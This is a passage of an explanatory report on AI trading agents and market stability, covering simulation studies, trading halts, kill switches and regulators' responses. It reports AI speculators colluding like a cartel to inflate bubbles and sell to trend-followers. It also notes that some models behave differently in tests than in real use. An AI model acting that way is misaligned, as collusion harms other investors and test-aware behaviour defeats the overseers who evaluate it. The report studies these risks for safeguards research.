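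The later experiments used programs that could also plan ahead. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market that also contains trend-followers, who buy because prices have risen, and traders who bet against wrong prices but have limited money. When the asset's true value rose, the programs bought together and pushed the price above that value. The trend-followers joined in, and the programs gradually sold to them. The same method worked in reverse when the value fell.

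The programs learned to cooperate when trend-following was strong, even though such a scheme should be hard to sustain. Once the price is high, each speculator has a reason to sell before the others do. It is also hard to punish a speculator that stops cooperating before a large bubble has formed.

More accurate information would not stop these programs, because they already have the asset's true value. Their objective rewards profit but not market stability, just as the shop's program doesn't account for who goes without toilet roll.

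Goldstein argues that experiments with AI carry over to real markets better than experiments with people, because a program can't distinguish a laboratory from a real market. This argument is only partly convincing. Even if the program behaves the same in both, the Lucas critique applies to the people it trades with, since real trend-followers who keep losing money might stop following trends.

### Why the results seem to conflict

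Hansen and Lee suggest that AI traders could make bubbles less common, while Wang and Saxena show them causing crashes. But in both experiments, the language models mostly acted on the information they received and paid little attention to why other traders might be buying or selling. This behaviour helps when traders have different information, as in Hansen and Lee's game, where each trader got a separate hint and mistakes tended to cancel out. It can be disastrous when they all have the same information, as in Wang and Saxena's market, where nearly everyone got the same headline.

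Ross and colleagues blame similar reasoning, while Kohli blames similar selling rules. Much of this disagreement comes from the number of assets. With one asset, traders can't switch to another, so a shared mistake always moves the whole market. With 20, mistakes about individual shares can offset each other. Kohli's results match those of Ross and colleagues when a false signal makes every adviser pessimistic about the whole market. In both studies, using more providers is a weak defence against an error that all of them share.

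It is less clear whether better models would help. Ross and colleagues found that more capable models behaved more alike, and whether that helps or harms depends on whether they are right. None of the language-model experiments used the strongest models available by late 2026.

A study from outside finance suggests that diversity is not always a remedy. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues (2026) studied four simulated settings in which people shared resources. The group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. A single agent is the most concentrated arrangement, but it can take account of everybody's needs. For example, one program ordering toilet roll for every shop in a city could share out a shortage, while a hundred different programs would still compete for the same deliveries.

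### Were any of the events new to the traders?

The researchers scripted all the disturbances in these experiments, and the traders were already prepared for most of them in some way:

| Study | What happened | What the traders already had |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | The asset's value jumped twice | A signal that followed each jump |
| Wang and Saxena | A false headline appeared | Probably many similar headlines in their training data |
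| Kohli | Past crashes happened again | Fixed rules for volatility and losses |
| Goldstein | The asset's value rose or fell | Long practice in the same kind of market |
| Hansen and Lee | The colours of the hints changed meaning | An explanation of the new meaning |

Replaying a famous event can test a language model's memory instead of its judgement. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. When Wang and Saxena showed Gemini this message, it sold its shares in 28% of cases, and most of its other replies mentioned the hack or called the message a hoax. When they replaced "Barack Obama" in the message with "the President", it sold in 96%. Gemini apparently recognised the original hoax, but this didn't help it spot a slightly different one.

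Hansen and Lee came closest to testing an unfamiliar situation. In one variation, they used red for the good hint and green for the bad one, reversing their usual meaning in financial markets. The models did the opposite of what their hints implied in about a quarter of all decisions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong. Llama 3 often treated green as good news despite the instructions, and sometimes followed the crowd. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most advanced of the four, was hardly affected.

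This resembles the first morning of panic buying, when familiar inputs suddenly call for a different response. But the models failed even though their instructions explained the change, and an unprecedented event would come without that explanation. The newest model's success is encouraging, but it shows only that the model could follow an unusual instruction. It doesn't show whether the model would have noticed the change by itself.

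A harder test would change how the market works without telling the models, as in the Monopoly tests. For example, the price could fall below zero in a market where it had always been positive. Even that might not be new to a model whose training data covers the negative oil prices of April 2020, so the researchers would have to invent something that has never happened in a real market.

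## Market-wide safeguards and the evidence for them

A safeguard that responds only to prices can work even in an event no trader has seen before. After the crash of October 1987, Nicholas Brady's task force recommended "circuit breakers", rules that stop trading after a large fall, and US exchanges adopted them a year later. Central banks are now asking whether such rules will be enough if AI agents take over more of the trading.

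### Halts, price bands and kill switches

In a market-wide halt, all of a country's stock exchanges stop trading at the same moment. The US thresholds date from 2013 and depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close:

| Fall in the index | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
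| 20% | Closed for the day | Closed for the day |

The 15-minute halt gives traders time to find out what has happened, check their programs and raise money. Trading in each share then restarts with an auction, in which the exchange picks the price at which the most shares can be traded.

A price band applies to a single share. For most large US companies, and for most of the day, no trade can take place more than 5% above or below the average price of the previous five minutes. If that average is $40, the band runs from $38 to $42, which prevents sales at one cent, like those of May 2010. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

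A kill switch cancels all of one firm's unfilled orders and blocks new ones. European Union rules have required algorithmic trading firms to have one since 2018. Knight Capital, a US trading firm, needed one on 1 August 2012, after it installed new software on seven of its eight servers but missed the last. Old code on that server flooded the market with orders. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the other seven, which made the problem worse. The firm lost more than $460 million, most of it within 45 minutes. Cutting its connection to the exchanges would have limited the loss even before anyone found the fault.

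A kill switch doesn't undo the trades a firm has already made. If many firms use theirs at once, a falling market loses buyers, as happened in May 2010 when firms' trading programs paused.

### Acting on the price alone

A halt can work even when nobody recognises the situation, because its trigger depends only on how far the index has fallen since the previous day's close. A pandemic, a false headline or a fault in a popular trading model would each set it off if it pushed the index down far enough. An OOD detector compares an input with past data, so it can go wrong when the past is a poor guide. False alarms also do little harm to most investors, since a halt can last only 15 minutes.

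But the rule misses any event that doesn't show up in the index. In August 2007 hedge funds that traded by formula had record losses in a week when the S&P 500 never fell by as much as 3% in a day. A halt also doesn't fix the underlying problem, because funds that have borrowed too much still owe the money when trading restarts.

A halt might also slow fast investors down, which would help in Danielsson and Uthemann's model of investors racing to leave. But the model assumes that everybody decides at the same moment, while real investors can anticipate a halt and try to leave before it.

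### The rush to sell before a halt

Economists call the rush to sell before a market-wide halt the magnet effect, because the threshold for the halt seems to pull the price towards it. Suppose a fund has to sell some shares today, and selling immediately would cost it 0.5% in worse prices. If it waits and the market closes until the next morning, it expects to lose 3%. If the probability of closure is *q*, waiting costs *q* × 3% on average, so the fund should sell immediately when *q* is above about 17%. Its sale then pushes the index closer to the threshold, which raises *q* for the next fund. A 15-minute halt gives the fund much less reason to hurry, because it can still sell that afternoon.

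China had the worst experience with market-wide trading halts. In January 2016 its exchanges began halting trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300, an index of large companies, moved by 5%, and closing for the rest of the day when it moved by 7%. The index fell through both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule. On 7 January it reached the first threshold within 15 minutes of the opening, and the second within minutes of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the rule that night.

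The threshold for closing the market was only two percentage points beyond the threshold for the short halt. Moves of that size were common there, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had to do so quickly. In the US, the gap is 13 points.

The rule probably doesn't explain the whole fall. Investors were also worried that the currency was weakening and that a ban on sales by large shareholders was due to expire that week. Shares rose the day after the rule was suspended, but by the end of the month the Shanghai index had lost more than a fifth of its value, with about half of that loss coming after the suspension.

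The US halts have a better record. The S&P 500 reached the 7% threshold on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, but did not fall as far as 13% on any of them. An industry working group that included the exchanges concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm. This is some of the best evidence that a safeguard can work in an event few traders had planned for. But the exchanges were judging their own rule, and on three of the four days the index closed lower than it had been when trading stopped. The five-second halt of 2010 is also favourable evidence, though in both cases it is unclear what prices would have done without a halt.

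Price bands worked poorly on 24 August 2015, when a wave of selling at the opening triggered nearly 1,300 trading pauses. Most were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Dealers normally buy a fund when it is cheaper than its basket, but that morning they couldn't tell what some baskets were worth because trading in many of the shares had opened late or paused. Some funds fell much further than the shares they held. The index was down only about 5%, too little to trigger a market-wide halt, which would have stopped trading in the funds and the shares together.

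### Markets that nobody can stop

All these rules need an exchange, or a few linked exchanges, that can observe the price and refuse trades. Most bonds and currencies are traded over the counter, in private deals between banks, dealers and funds. These markets may have no agreed price on which to base a threshold. If one trading platform stops, its customers can move to another or trade by phone.

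Adrian (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, remarks prepared for a European Central Bank forum, warns that circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well in such markets. Models already account for much of the trading in shares, currencies and the most actively traded government bonds. Generative AI makes strategies faster to write, test and put into use, and Adrian worries that automated trading will spread from these markets to ones where assets are harder to sell. He offers no evidence that this has happened yet, but the mechanism is plausible, and fast trading does the most damage when there are few buyers.

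Authorities have other tools for these markets. When pension funds had to sell UK government bonds quickly in September 2022, the Bank of England steadied the price by buying bonds. It is also considering limits on borrowing, which would apply before a crisis begins. Hedge funds often borrow against government bonds in the repo market, where the lender can insist on a "haircut", lending less than the bonds are worth. With a 2% haircut, a fund needs $2 of its own money for every $100 of bonds, and loses half of that money if the price falls by 1%. With a 10% haircut, it loses a tenth.

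The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) covers the November meeting of the committee that watches for threats to the UK financial system. It notes that haircuts in part of this market are low and often zero. The Bank has studied a compulsory minimum haircut and plans to publish a roadmap for reform in the first half of 2027. Like a halt, a minimum haircut doesn't depend on anybody predicting what will cause the next fall. It would allow funds to absorb larger losses before they had to sell.

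### How official views changed

Two years earlier, Jonathan Hall, an external member of that committee, publicly discussed trading programs based on deep learning in *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024). According to the newsletter FIN, he worried that such programs could make markets brittle and highly correlated, and that their incentives could diverge from the public good.

Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee on 15 October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He mentioned herding as a possible future risk and described the Bank's job as monitoring, which included asking "Is there a new risk we haven't thought about?"

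The Treasury Committee judged that the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority were taking a wait-and-see approach and "not doing enough" (Jones, *Financial services exposed to ‘serious harm’ from AI risks*, 2026). The Bank disagreed. Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, told the committee in a letter that the Bank was running scenarios and simulations, including tests for herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

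In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. She added that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action "is unlikely to be realistic". Even the 300 agents in Wang and Saxena's simulated market, each making a decision every four minutes, would give a reviewer 75 decisions a minute to check.

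Breeden raised two possible replacements, both as questions for research. One is a guardrail, like a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Stopping everybody would be much like today's halts. To stop only AI agents, exchanges would need to know which orders came from them, and trading records don't normally contain this. Stopping only the agents would also remove any that were buying.

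The other is to include public policy aims in the agents' objectives. An agent might, for example, maximise

profit − λ × (its effect on market stability)

where the second term measures harm and λ sets how much the harm counts. This would address the gap in the objectives of Goldstein's speculators, which rewarded profit and nothing else. But a firm that set λ to zero would earn more than its rivals, so the rule would have to be compulsory. Somebody would also have to define the harm. If the definition were simply "moving the price", it would reward agents for trading less on what they know, which is what Goldstein's programs did when they behaved like a cartel. And data from ordinary days would teach the agent little about the harm it might do in a crisis.

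International work is at an earlier stage. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, opened a consultation on 10 June 2026 on sound practices for adopting AI responsibly, according to Breeden's speech. Good practice inside each firm helps, but it wouldn't by itself prevent the damage that well-run firms can do by all selling at the same time.

By November, Hall's public warnings were stronger. In *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, Jakubowski (2026) reports that he said autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. A week later his committee discussed AI agents in payments and markets. It recorded that "individually intended actions could nevertheless produce destabilising collective outcomes", and that authorities will need to assess whether system-level safeguards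 are adequate as agents become faster and more autonomous.

Officials' tone has changed more than their view of the present danger. In March 2026 the committee found little evidence that advanced AI was being used in ways that posed systemic risk, and in November it still thought that agents had a limited role in systemically important functions. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reports that traders also expect people to stay in the job for a while, because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Officials' expectations of safeguards have changed more. In 2025 Hall said that the Bank would first take any concerns to the firms involved, but in November 2026 the committee accepted that controls inside firms may not be enough.

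The committee also discussed agents that act for consumers, which trading halts don't cover. If thousands of agents noticed on the same morning that one bank paid more interest, or heard the same rumour about another, they could move deposits within minutes. A bank that refused withdrawals for 15 minutes might start a panic, even though a stock exchange can halt trading for that long without much alarm. The committee wants it to be possible to trace which agent acted, for whom and with what permissions. Some banks have already restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts.

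Mechanical selling can happen without AI agents, as two cases in the same record show. When AI-related shares fell after the US midterm elections, some hedge funds made the fall worse by cutting their borrowing. There is evidence that South Korean funds that use borrowing to multiply an index's daily moves had the same effect. Like the portfolio insurers in 1987, such a fund has to sell after a fall, in its case to keep its borrowing in proportion. The damage to other markets was limited in both cases.

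### Project Logos

The research that Breeden mentioned includes Project Logos, which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, is running with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) page describes a simulated market in which language models act as asset managers. They receive information, divide money between investments and must respect constraints over time. Other asset managers follow fixed rules, so the researchers can compare the two kinds of manager under the same conditions.

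The main aim is to learn what makes the language models' decisions more or less correlated. The researchers also plan to examine how agents amplify stress and explore ways of changing their behaviour, according to the BIS project summary, which lists a proof of concept and a report as planned outputs. The project was still under way when BIS last updated the page on 4 June 2026, and no results were given there.

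The design gives language models that manage money risk limits, which Hansen and Lee's language models lacked and Kohli's simple programs had. It could show whether the model or the risk limits do more to make the systems sell together. If the limits did more, as in Kohli's simulation, a regulator would have more reason to look at firms' risk limits than at their choice of model.

### AI systems run by the authorities

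Danielsson and Uthemann propose that financial authorities run their own AI systems, because human officials will be too slow in a crisis that unfolds within minutes. The authorities would connect these systems directly to private firms' AI systems to find out how the firms' systems would respond to a given event. They would also set up facilities that lend automatically when certain conditions are met.

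Suppose an authority's system queries ten banks' systems for the amount each would sell if share prices fell by 5%, and each returns $2 billion. If the market can absorb only $8 billion a day, the $20 billion total reveals a danger that no single bank could see. The authority can then estimate how far those sales would lower prices and repeat the query at the new price. The Bank of England has already run multi-round exercises with firms to study how they behave as they learn of each other's actions. Breeden suggests that AI could take this further, perhaps with a "digital twin" of the financial system in which authorities could simulate these interactions.

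An obvious objection is that the authorities' systems would face the same unknown unknowns as everyone else's. Danielsson and Uthemann raise this problem about automated supervision. An authority that used the same models and data vendors as the banks could share their mistakes and wrongly confirm that all was well.

Asking firms' systems about effects instead of causes partly answers the objection. An official can ask what would happen if prices fell by 15% and half the dealers stopped trading, without having to imagine a cause such as a pandemic. The answers would come from the systems in use now, so they wouldn't depend on how banks behaved in 2008. But someone has to choose the questions, and a question about share prices won't uncover a problem in the payment system. The answers could also be wrong. Breeden notes evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use.

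A warning is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Danielsson (2025), in the slides *AI and financial stability*, lists gaps between regulators among attackers' advantages, since an attacker needs only one weakness while defenders have to watch everywhere. Automatic lending would avoid some of the delay in acting on a warning, and like a trading halt, it could respond to an event that no system had recognised. As with a halt, though, firms that knew the trigger could plan around it, for instance by borrowing more because they expected a rescue.
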